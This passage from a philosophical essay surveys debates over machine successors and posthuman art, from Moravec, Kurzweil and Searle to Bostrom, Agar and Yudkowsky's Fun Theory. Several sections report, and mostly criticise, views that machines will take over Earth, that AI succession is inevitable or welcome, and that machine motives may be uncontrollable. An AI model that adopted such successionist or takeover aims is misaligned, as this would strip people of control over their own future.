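4. Human minds will therefore have to change until they resemble the artificial ones, or else dwindle, apart from a few with a special market.

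Moravec based the second step on sensory deprivation tanks, where people begin to hallucinate after some hours. He argued that a copied human mind would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and would have to see data as something familiar, such as account entries as gold coins. He compared such a mind to a person in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few humans might make a living from "human-flavored art". Others would save money by giving up the simulated body, and then by buying faster mental procedures from the artificial minds.

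His storage estimate shows how large the handicap would be. Writing 10¹⁵ for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, it runs as follows:

- A human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits.
- A body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person.
- A city of a million people takes 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms to the bit it could store 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities.
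- A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars could hold 10⁴¹ cities.
- The visible universe, with 10¹¹ galaxies, could hold 10⁵² cities.

Moravec gave the last figure as 10⁵¹, which is too low by a factor of ten, but the error doesn't affect his point. The estimate requires taking the Sun apart, because the planets have far too few atoms.

By these numbers, a composer who kept a simulated body would need a thousand times as much storage as an equally good composer without one. Customers might pay that much extra for human work, as some people do for handmade furniture, but only if they cared who made it.

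The same numbers weaken his conclusion. Eight billion people would fill 8,000 of these cities, and a single solar system has room for 10³⁰ of them. Keeping everyone alive, simulated bodies included, would take up almost none of that room. Humans would disappear only if they owned nothing and nobody gave them space, so the argument depends on its first step, an assumption about property rather than intelligence.

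Moravec himself dropped that assumption for life on Earth. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagined people voting to tax robot companies and living on the proceeds. The companies would compete for human customers with inventions that included "personalized works of art that stir the emotions like nothing before". Machines would make better art than people, but they would make it for human tastes, so people could follow it. Anyone who wanted to grow beyond human limits would have to leave for space, where the slow are likely to be "eaten". He did not expect the human retirement on Earth to last. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, he said that the machines in space would eventually want the planet, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless".

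Winning such a competition would show that the winners' work paid for the memory it used, not that their art was better. An advertising jingle can pay for its memory more easily than a string quartet can.

Two of Moravec's descriptions also conflict. He called the machines our descendants, and told Platt that they would be "a continuation of us". But in *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that their affairs would stand to human concerns "as ours are to those of bacteria". People have bacteria among their distant ancestors, yet nobody would say that we carry on a bacterial way of life. If the comparison is right, the machines would keep human culture as a museum keeps its exhibits. Moravec did think they would revisit it, replaying human history in perfect detail so many times that we are almost certainly living in a replay now.

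Moravec was less extreme in *After Life*, where he imagined people "staring stupidly" at machines that described their discoveries in baby-talk. They would understand something of the discoveries, as readers of popular physics do, but it troubled him that they would have no part in the work. He proposed that they copy their minds into machines to join in.

### Kurzweil's alternative

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people, agreed that machines would overtake the human brain but expected people to keep up by merging with them. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, reports his forecast that most people would have brain implants in the 2020s to improve their memory, thinking and creativity, and would be able to copy their minds into computers in the 2030s.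 In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the singularity in 2045 and predicted that there would then be no distinction between human and machine.

His forecasts for the arts are unusually specific. In his 1990 book, he predicted that musicians would make most commercial music on computer-based synthesizers. This was broadly right, although people still composed the music. In his later forecasts, most of them from the 1999 book, machines do a growing share of the creative work.

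| Due | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A computer beats the world chess champion | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| 2009 | Most visual art comes from artists working with intelligent software, and musicians routinely play with machine partners | Missed. Artists used computers widely by 2009, but image generators reached the general public only in 2022 |
| 2019 | Machine painters, musicians and authors win reputations of their own, usually with human backers | Late and partial, with more success in music and images than in literature |
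| 2020s | Most people have brain implants that improve memory and creativity | Far off. Implants remain medical devices for conditions such as deafness and paralysis |
| 2029 | Many of the leading artists are machines that no longer need human backers | Not yet due |

Two events show that the forecast for 2019 matches what happened only loosely. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made by a French collective using a neural network. It fetched $432,500, at least partly because of its novelty. In 2025 a song credited to an AI country singer topped one of *Billboard*'s sales charts, though that takes only a few thousand downloads.

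Across the rows, machines have come much closer to Kurzweil's forecasts than people have. Machines now write songs and prove theorems, but hardly anyone has had an implant to think better. His promise that people would not fall behind depends on their merging with machines, the part of the programme that has made the least progress.

Moravec had already written that a copied mind that kept exchanging its human parts for more efficient ones would become clear and broad in its thinking, but "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Kurzweil's reasoning implies a similar outcome if the implants arrive, because he expected the machine part of our thinking to grow exponentially while the biological part stood still. If the machine part began at one per cent of the biological part and doubled every year, it would be larger after seven years and more than a thousand times larger after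 seventeen, when the brain would contribute less than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

Kurzweil had two replies. First, he argued that a person is a pattern, which survives the gradual replacement of its parts just as it already survives the replacement of atoms in the body. That may show that the person survives, but not that they remain human, since a tadpole survives as a frog without remaining a tadpole. Second, he argued in the 2005 book that the essence of being human is to reach beyond our limits, so whatever results from the merger will count as human. This settles what to call the result, but not whether someone who loves Schubert's songs now would still love them after the merger.

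### Weizenbaum, Joy and Lanier

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had escaped from Nazi Germany as a boy. In a conversation from around the turn of the century, which appears in Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he declined to argue about whether Moravec's machines were possible. He was concerned with the picture of human beings behind them. He accepted that people process information and that comparing them with computers is useful in science, but he rejected the claim that a person is nothing more than an information-processing system.

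Weizenbaum gave the example of a young man who feels a hand on his shoulder. The touch means one thing if he has just quarrelled with his girlfriend and another if the police are looking for him, so we have to know his story to understand it. Weizenbaum thought that every person is the product of such a history, and that a machine with a different history would therefore always differ from a human, however clever it became. He also warned against taking comfort in whatever computers still did badly, because that makes the machine the measure of human worth. His warning has held up, since anyone who had based human dignity on chess would have had to abandon that argument in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

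Weizenbaum's attack on Moravec was more extreme. He accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and Platt reports that he considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum told Pörksen that he was not calling Moravec a Nazi. He saw in both a contempt for actual people and a fantasy of a perfect new man, and he feared that people who think of others as "meat machines" would find their disappearance easier to bear. The comparison is unfair as a judgment of deeds, because Moravec wanted people to have a choice about leaving their bodies, but it is harder to dismiss as a point about attitude, given how calmly he described the end of life on Earth.

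Moravec recalled the dispute in April 2026, at 77, in an interview retold in Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). When Weizenbaum spoke of genocide at a debate in Germany, Moravec's reaction was that no species lasts for ever. That is true, but it no more defends genocide than the fact that everyone dies defends killing someone.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, attacked these ideas in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*. He described hearing Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar in 1998 and realising that Kurzweil's forecasts might come true. His main argument was that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. He also thought that people who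 moved their minds into machines would probably not remain themselves, and that robots would not be our children in any sense. Joy had no proof of this, but Moravec had conceded nearly as much.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought Joy had taken the forecasts too seriously. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) he argued that hardware improves exponentially but software does not. Programs become brittle and unmanageable as they grow, so faster chips would not by themselves produce a superior mind.

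Events have gone against this argument because it relied, as Moravec did, on the assumption that programmers would write an intelligent machine's abilities line by line. In 1989 Moravec had said that artificial neural networks were at their best in simple learning of the kind found in slugs. Today's leading systems are neural networks that acquire most of their abilities from training on data. Huxiu reports that Moravec still considers his timetable roughly right but was surprised by how the machines came about. In one respect they fit his idea of inheritance better than the modules he had imagined, since they learn from an enormous stock of human writing. But he had also counted on people to write the machines' motives, and he now doubts that anyone can control them.

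Lanier also made an argument that does not depend on software. When a person judges a machine to be intelligent, either the machine has become more capable or the person has lowered the standard. Someone who gets used to bland songs may find a machine's songs as good as any. Nobody can lower the standard in this way for a checked proof, so the worry applies mainly to the arts and philosophy.

### Searle on understanding

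Searle's objection was that a program cannot understand anything merely by running. In a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols and passes out excellent answers. He still understands no Chinese. Searle drew the general argument from this case:

1. Programs work by manipulating symbols according to their form.
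2. Minds have thoughts with meaning.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to make a mind.

The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system, with its rulebook and files, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Kurzweil replied that no single neuron understands English either, yet a brain does. The dispute is about the third step, and philosophers have not settled it.

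If Searle is right, machines could still do better work than people, because his argument doesn't limit the answers they can give. The argument does more damage to the idea that machines could inherit human culture. Programs that stored and played Schubert's songs without understanding them would preserve the songs, but nobody would be left to whom they meant anything. The problem is even more serious for Kurzweil, because a person who copied her mind into a computer and let her body die would have left behind only a convincing imitation.

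Kurzweil, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, expected people to settle the question of machine consciousness "politically", because machines would argue their case so well. Searle's Chinese room is a warning against this, because its answers would be equally convincing.

In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Roger Penrose (1990) likewise observed that anyone who accepts that all thought is computation seems compelled to accept that faster computers will supersede humanity. He rejected that premise and held that mathematicians' insight goes beyond what any computation can do. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures by computation. Penrose could still maintain that they do so without understanding, which would bring his position close to Searle's.

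### Religion and ideology

Platt remarked that an artificial intelligence powerful and loving enough to re-create humanity is "basically a vision of a god", and Moravec told him that his own ideas about resurrection were not very different from those of early theologians. Later critics have objected to this resemblance to religion. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats the nickname "the rapture of the geeks" and writes that many such stories could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing their meaning.

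In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a political version of the charge. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed quality and tried to breed better ones. They argued that the same ideals now drive the race to build general AI, at the expense of people who are already badly off.

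The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Kepler looked for planetary laws partly because he believed that God had made the heavens harmonious, and his laws still describe how the planets move. Likewise, whether a machine can surpass human mathematicians depends on what machines can do, whatever the origin of the idea. Grba's substitution test also fails for present-day systems, because "a deity proved the theorem" does not specify which program to run or how to check its work.

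The reply is weaker when the claim is that a future would be *good*. Observation cannot confirm such a claim as it confirmed Kepler's laws, and the claim often rests on values its supporters have never examined. If Moravec's followers rank minds by power and efficiency, it is reasonable to ask where they got that ranking. The answer would not refute them, but it might show that they assumed what they needed to argue for. Apart from the question of origins, Grba points out that a singularity would be a unique event, so nobody can test a method of forecasting it against earlier cases.

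### The debate on machine successors in 2025 and 2026

Moravec's view is now called AI successionism, and some people who build AI support it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (a method of training machines by reward), defended a version of it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He concluded that succession by machines or enhanced humans is inevitable, and that people could choose to be as proud of these successors as parents are of their children.

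Even if succession is inevitable, that does not mean people should welcome it. Intelligence also does not reliably bring humans power; most philosophers, for example, have little. Sutton's argument is more plausible for machines that people put in charge of companies and armies, but then the outcome depends on decisions that people could still make differently.

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Sutton. According to an essay by Vincent Lê, discussed in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), Land finds the prospect of a world without humans joyous and thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way.

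Opponents disagree about how widespread such views are. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traces the technology industry's belief in human obsolescence back to Moravec. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the new term makes the problem look too small. Torres argues that many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. That is close to Kurzweil's position, but some transhumanists want enhancement to be a choice and expect ordinary humans to live on beside the enhanced.

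Resignation may be more common than enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but the only alternative he could see was everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found this attitude common there and objected that it leaves people little room to determine their own future.

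Few of these writers ask what the successors would do with the culture they took over, but Chakrabarti does in *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*. He proposes that a world without people might still be worth having if its machines made and enjoyed art, then gives reasons to doubt that they would. People make art partly because they cannot see into one another's minds, while superintelligent machines might simply read one another's code, and a single planet-wide mind would have nobody to address. He also suggests that such machines might make things for pleasure, to study the humans who built them, or as gifts for aliens they had not yet met. His reasons for doubt apply only to art as communication, and people also hum to themselves when nobody is listening.

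## 2002 to 2014: Whether posthuman art and thought would be good for us

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly forecast what would happen to human culture. In the following decade, philosophers argued about whether it would be good for people to become posthuman and then make and enjoy music and ideas that no present human can follow. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that it could be. Some of his critics thought that becoming posthuman would destroy human nature. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, raised the subtler objection that posthuman lives might be excellent and still not be good for us.

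### What chimpanzees cannot grasp

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argued roughly as follows:

1. Human bodies and brains limit what we can think, feel and do, and what they allow is probably a tiny part of what is physically possible.
2. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and friendships, because they lack the brainpower.
3. We have no reason to think that humans are free of such limits, so we may be just as unable to understand posthuman thoughts and concerns.
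4. Some of what lies beyond our range may be extremely valuable.
5. So we have a reason to develop the means of going there and finding out.

The chimpanzee analogy supports the third step well enough. A chimpanzee that could not imagine anything better than ripe figs would be wrong to conclude that nothing better existed, and people who cannot imagine anything better than Schubert may be making the same mistake. The analogy supports the last step less well, because it is not obvious that a chimpanzee, which wants figs, has any reason to want string quartets. We think chimpanzees are missing something because we have quartets and they do not.

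In his 2008 essay, Bostrom added an argument from size. He imagined a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. Even before exploring it, the tribe could reasonably suppose that so much land contains something of great value. Bostrom thought the range of possible posthuman lives was similarly larger than the human range, with more thoughts to think and more musical structures to create.

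The number of possibilities alone is weak evidence of their value. A piano has 88 keys, so there are about 10¹⁹⁴ ways of playing a hundred notes one after another, and nearly all of them would bore everybody. The argument is stronger if posthumans could do everything we can and more, because adding to a collection never makes its best item worse. But perhaps they could not do everything we can, since someone who hears all the voices of a fugue without effort cannot have the pleasure of slowly learning to pick them out.

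Bostrom also cited people who already have unusual abilities. In his experience, gifted musicians are at least as eager as other people to become more musical. He guessed that this would hold even in solitary confinement, where nobody would pay or admire them. He argued that it would be odd if greater ability were rewarding up to the human maximum and then suddenly stopped being so. He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and that some people may have become good at music because they already cared about it unusually strongly. Although a sudden stop would be a strange coincidence, the rewards could decline gradually without one.

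### Values we may already have

Even if posthuman music were marvellous, someone who loves Schubert might ask why it should matter to her. Bostrom answered with a theory from the American philosopher David Lewis's 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*. The summary to its online reissue (Lewis, 2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In Bostrom's version, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and thought about them as clearly as you could.

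The phrase "want to want" excludes mere cravings, since a smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't. The condition about acquaintance allows for values that people have not yet discovered. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, repeats Agar's example of a music lover who does not yet understand Bach's Mass in B minor. If he would enjoy the Mass once properly acquainted with it, it may already be among his musical values.

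Bostrom extended the theory to goods that no living person can become acquainted with. Suppose we would want to want posthuman music if we could take it in. Then it is a value for us now, because of dispositions we already have, and only the limits of our ears and brains prevent us from finding out. On this view, people who became posthuman would be fulfilling values they had held all along without knowing it, rather than giving up their own values for alien ones.

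Bostrom said only that some posthuman goods may pass this test. In the 2008 essay he conceded that even if everybody thought it desirable to become posthuman, they could still be wrong, because better information might change their minds. Vaccari objected that Bostrom was asking people to accept an unknown as a reason. People can sensibly take up kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because they know that it is fairly safe and that they enjoy flying. All they know about posthuman music is that it would be music and that they like music.

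### A letter from a possible future

Bostrom (2008) also made his case as fiction in *Letter from Utopia*, whose narrator is the reader's possible future self and asks the reader to make that future real. The narrator calls for people to stop ageing, expand their minds and increase their well-being, and discusses the arts under the second of these. The narrator lists faculties that people already have, including music, humour, mathematics and storytelling, and asks the reader to imagine a world in which all the music had dried up. The narrator says the loss would be immense, but people who had never had an ear for music would not notice it. The narrator suggests that we may be missing other arts in the same way, and asks "what other harmonies are there in the air" that we cannot hear.

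This is the most persuasive passage in the letter, but we know what music is worth only because we have it. We cannot tell in advance which of the faculties we lack would be as valuable. Bostrom elsewhere mentioned animals that sense electricity or the direction of north, but a human who gained a sense of north might not find it very moving.

The narrator has read all our libraries "in the blink of an eye" and compares human high culture to a coral reef that humble polyps have built up over a thousand years, which praises the culture more than the people who made it. The narrator also assures the reader that Utopia would feel like home after a visit of one day. This is close to Lewis's test, but a visitor would need new ears to hear the new harmonies, and so would already have changed.

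Andy Miah (2007), who writes on the ethics of enhancement, answered an early version of the letter in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, using the voice of the narrator's "Previous Self". He said that he could not separate the bliss of a long relationship from the hardship he and his partner had been through. He thought some hardships, such as raising a child, were worth keeping, but others, such as kidney stones, were not. He also doubted that posthuman capacities were beyond his imagination, since people had imagined human flight as long ago as the myth of Icarus. However, the myth shows only that people could imagine having wings, which is easier than imagining a sense that nobody has ever had.

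Miah's best criticism is his postscript, in which he reports a second letter, apparently from the narrator's successors, warning that everything has gone wrong and that the first letter was a trick. A reader who cannot imagine Utopia has to take the narrator's word for it, and the narrator will exist only if the reader agrees.

### Human nature and dignity

The American bioethicist Leon Kass thought that people who tried to become more than human would end up less than human. Reason's *On Human Dignity* reports a lecture in which he named "trans-humanist" science as a threat to human dignity. Kass argued that every creature has its own nature, so turning a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach plainly would. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Kass predicted that mastery over our own nature would inevitably lead to mediocrity, "debasement of taste, souls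 without loves and longings", and finally to man as "a contented cow".

Kass's argument is a serious one for the arts, because much of the greatest art is about wanting what one cannot have and losing the people one loves. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), which Kass told his readers to read, a ruler explains that his society cannot produce tragedies like *Othello* because it has abolished the instability they depend on. People who had used technology to remove their grief might lose the ability to write an elegy, and then the ability to see why anyone would want one. The narrator of the *Letter from Utopia* says that we cannot miss faculties we have never had, and if that is right, posthumans might likewise not miss faculties they had given up.

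Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who served with Kass on the President's Council on Bioethics, was more concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that all humans share an essential quality, which he called Factor X, and that it entitles everyone to equal respect. Two years later, when *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, found three assumptions in his argument:

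- There is a human essence.
- Only beings that have it possess intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
- Enhancement would destroy it.

Fukuyama also warned in *Foreign Policy* that our good qualities are connected to our bad ones. He wrote that if we never felt jealousy, we would never feel love. This matters more for art than the argument about rights does, because someone who tried to remove only jealousy might also remove love, and with it the reason to write love songs.

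Bostrom's *In defense of posthuman dignity* replied to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a tendency to murder, so the fact that something is natural does not show that we should keep it. He also argued that *Brave New World* is a poor warning against enhancement because its inhabitants are not posthuman. Their rulers deliberately stunt their minds and discourage independent thought. He would leave decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents, not governments, to avoid such a world.

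He then separated two meanings of dignity: moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, and excellence or nobility of character. He argued that posthumans could have both. Western societies had extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without taking it away from those who already had it, so they could extend it to posthumans too. He also pointed out that we might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet literacy and supermarkets have not made us base.

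Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama about rights is convincing. If a visitor from another planet had consciousness and a sense of right and wrong, we would not refuse her rights because she lacked a human essence. His reply to Kass is less complete. Bostrom is right about the novel, but free people could also drift into contentment, each taking a little relief from grief for understandable reasons. He proposes education, encouragement and persuasion as remedies, but nobody knows whether they would be enough. The *Letter from Utopia* partly concedes Fukuyama's point about jealousy and love, since its narrator warns that every emotion has a function and that people should prune theirs with care.

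Kass had also appealed to what he called the wisdom of repugnance, the idea that disgust can reveal a wrong before anyone has an argument against it. Goldin (2023), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, objected that such an appeal too easily defends irrational bias. Bostrom cited as a relevant case the critics in the 1970s who wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* argued that Bostrom had drawn on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity but left out Kolnai's warnings against the kind of world Bostrom then imagined.

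Even if Bostrom is entirely right about posthuman dignity, it remains an open question whether posthuman art and thought would be good for us. A posthuman composer could have full legal rights and a noble character, and her music might still not benefit us.

### Agar and Jane Austen

In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) granted that there is nothing inferior about being posthuman, and he thought the same of being a chimpanzee. But given what he cared about, he thought it would be imprudent for him to become either. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he had argued that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another.

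Agar's best example is Jane Austen. We care about her novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and because we are roughly the same kind of being as her characters. A mind that could predict every move in a courtship from the first conversation might find little of interest in *Emma*. A devoted reader who became such a mind would have lost something she loved. He thought that most people's deepest attachments, including those to husbands and wives, also depend on human-level capacities.

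In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar also argued that we value achievements partly because we can put ourselves in the achiever's place and imagine more or less accurately how it was done, which he called veridical engagement. We can do this with a great human runner but not with a being that crosses a continent in a second. The claim seems too strong for art and mathematics. Few listeners can imagine how Bach improvised a fugue, and mathematicians who worked on Ramanujan's formulas often had no idea how he had found them, but they still valued the results highly. The claim is more plausible for our interest in the maker. People read composers' letters and visit their houses, and it is hard to imagine doing that for a mind we had nothing in common with.

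Bostrom had considered the worry that human culture would lose its appeal. He replied that someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs, and a lover of Cézanne in a sunrise. He added that if posthumans did lose interest in some simple things, they could make up for it by creating new ones. The first reply shows that greater sophistication need not spoil simpler pleasures. But people who enjoy both Schoenberg and folk songs have the same kind of mind as the people who sang the songs, so their example is weak evidence about a much larger gap between minds. The second reply would not console the reader of *Emma*, who wanted to keep what she had.

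Bostrom also replied to an argument about flourishing. Some people argue that it would not be good for a human to become posthuman, just as it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, since each thrives in its own way. Bostrom answered that what is good for people, unlike plants, depends partly on what they care about. Agar could agree, because his argument is also about what people care about. Bostrom accepted that becoming posthuman could be bad for some individuals, such as a Mr Bloggs who is devoted to his wife, when one of her strongest wishes is that he not do it. Bostrom called this a special case, whereas Agar believed that something similar was true of most of us. They disagree largely about how many of our commitments and pleasures would survive the change, which nobody has been able to test.

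Bostrom's most appealing argument compared becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has far greater capacities than she had as a baby and remembers almost nothing of babyhood, but we do not pity children for having to grow up. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argued, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. Agar replied that the adult's later judgment counts in deciding what is good for the child because most children want to grow up and can expect to do so. Someone who neither expects nor wants to become posthuman need not accept the judgment of an imaginary posthuman self. Agar thought this was true even if the change was gradual, since we would try to prevent dementia however slowly it came on. His example shows that a change is not good just because it is gradual, but it does not show that gradual enhancement is bad, because dementia only takes abilities away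 and enhancement adds them.

### Williams on boredom

An older argument suggests that a posthuman life might fail even if it contained only good things. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), which is about immortality rather than superintelligence, the English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her aged 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

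He began from the desires that give people a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. He called these desires categorical because a person does not want such things only on the condition of being alive. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same through an endless life, everything that could happen and mean something to a person of that character will eventually have happened. Her categorical desires will run out and she will be bored. If her character keeps changing, she may escape boredom, but it is unclear why she should look forward to that future as her own.

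Williams set two conditions for a person to be able to hope for such a future. She must clearly be the one who lives it, and her state then must be suitably related to the aims she has now in wanting to survive. He doubted that an endless life could meet both conditions without becoming boring. He also did not think intellectual work would solve the problem. A person can lose herself in an inquiry for a time, but he thought this did not show that she could find it endlessly satisfying as the particular person she was.

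The boredom half of the dilemma is open to doubt. In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer distinguished pleasures people want only once or a few times from those they can repeat indefinitely if they space them out, such as good meals and favourite music. Elina's boredom seems to reflect bad luck or a bad temperament. But Fischer's reply works better for rehearing a Schubert song than for composing or doing mathematics, where much of the point is to find something new.

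### Fun Theory

In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky answered this worry without mentioning Williams. He wanted to describe at least one kind of fun that would never run out, even for a mind able to rewrite itself. He chose solving complex new problems that break down into smaller ones.

He gave the example of a Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve one is fun, but solving the hundredth is relaxing at best. A smarter mind generalises better, so it exhausts a class of problems sooner. A human would see a four-dimensional version of the cube as a new challenge, while the smarter mind would see it as something it had already solved. Greater intelligence might therefore seem to lead to earlier boredom.

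Yudkowsky replied that the supply of new problems grows faster than the mind exhausts them. Each extra binary digit in a description doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are 1,024 with ten digits and over a million with twenty. A mind that can handle longer descriptions therefore has far more problems to choose from. He admitted that he couldn't prove that the number of *comprehensible* problems, or the amount of fun, grows this way. His only evidence was the step from apes to humans. We get bored by puzzles that could occupy an ape for years, but we have found many more that interest us.

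Yudkowsky also wanted to redesign the emotions so that posthumans would care about new problems. A mind could take pleasure in each stage of solving a problem as well as in the solution, just as we enjoy the smell, chewing and taste of a meal and not only finishing it. He accepted that caring about puzzles in this way would be arbitrary, but thought it no more arbitrary than our taste for fat. He also saw that some valued emotions depend on danger, since nobody could save a loved one's life in a perfectly safe world. He suggested games in which people could win only with one another's help, and wondered whether posthumans should keep a little unhappiness so that helping someone would still matter.

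Yudkowsky's later Fun Theory essays, published on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in December 2008 and January 2009, dealt more with challenge and with other minds. In *High Challenge*, he pointed out that people who play computer games do not want a button that wins the game for them. They want the right level of difficulty, so a good future would have to offer worthwhile activities as well as finished results. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a rich society and most humans have little effect on anything important. Yudkowsky thought that living alongside such superior minds would harm people even if the Minds treated them perfectly. He preferred not to create them as fellow members of society, at least at first, so that humans could remain the main characters in their own story.

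A ban on Minds would protect human composers from comparison with a far better composer, but it would also deprive listeners of that composer's music. People who cared mostly about the music might not agree to the ban. Bostrom returned in *Deep Utopia* (2024) to the question of what purpose people would have in a world where problems had been solved.

As an answer to Williams, Fun Theory has the strength of describing a posthuman good that people can already understand, because anyone who has enjoyed a hard puzzle knows roughly what a harder one would offer. That gives people today a better reason to want a posthuman life than Bostrom's unheard harmonies do. But the mind in Fun Theory avoids boredom by changing, since it keeps growing and may rewire its emotions. It therefore still has to meet Williams's condition that the future should fit the aims a person has now.

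### Becoming someone else to enjoy it

Agar thought Bostrom had misread Lewis, and they argued about it in *Human vs. Posthuman*, a set of letters in the *Hastings Center Report* (Hughes, Bostrom and Moreno 2007). Bostrom said he meant that if we examine our own values, we will find some that only posthuman capacities could fully realise. He insisted that he was not telling people to defer to posthumans, who might be clever and corrupt. Agar replied that Lewis was trying to explain the values we have now, not those we might acquire after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical enhancement. According to Agar, Lewis had expressly warned against imagining a thing in a way that changes what we value.

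Agar gave the example of a drunk woman who says she wants to drive home. Driving drunk is not among her values, because she would reject it if she vividly imagined the danger of driving with her own slowed reactions. A perfect being might drive safely after any amount of alcohol, but that is irrelevant to what she values. Agar concluded that posthumans' taste in music is equally irrelevant to what is musically valuable for us.

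He was right that the judge's values must stay fixed. A pill could give a woman a passion for carving table legs and also make her want to have that passion. If her approval after taking the pill were enough to make carving table legs one of her values, it would already be one before she took it, and so would anything else for which someone could make such a pill. Lewis's theory would then no longer distinguish between discovering a value and acquiring one from a pill.

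But the test would be too strict if it also required the judge's abilities to stay fixed. A newcomer to Bach's Mass may need months of practice before she can follow it. A deaf man whose hearing is restored remains the same person, and if he comes to love music, it seems fair to call music a good he had been missing. Lewis's theory can therefore allow a person to gain new abilities, as long as she still judges by what she cared about before. Some posthuman music might pass this test. A woman who loves the way the voices in a fugue answer one another would have her own reason to want new ears that let her follow twelve voices instead of three.

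Bostrom's conditions for remaining the same person fit this reading. In the 2008 essay, he thought the case that someone would remain the same person was strongest if the change adds abilities without removing old ones, happens gradually and by free choice, lets people go on using their old abilities, and preserves their memories and many of their relationships and basic desires. He contrasted this with turning Joe Bloggs into Joseph Haydn. Bloggs might agree that Haydn had the better life, but he could not benefit from becoming Haydn, because he would lose his own memories and personality and so would no longer exist.

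A person can approve of every step in a long series of changes and still end up somewhere she would never have chosen at the start. Suppose each step replaces one in twenty of her concerns, picked at random, and she approves of each step when she comes to it. After sixty steps, only about 5 per cent of her original concerns remain, and at the start she had no reason to approve of that result. Lewis's theory gives her a reason to take the first few steps, but that reason weakens as fewer of her original concerns survive.

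*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises the further problem that the view of personal identity transhumanists rely on weakens the ordinary reason for wanting to become posthuman. Transhumanists usually argue that people could survive being copied into a computer because a person is just a pattern, as Kurzweil held. But according to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that view implies that our own survival is not what matters.

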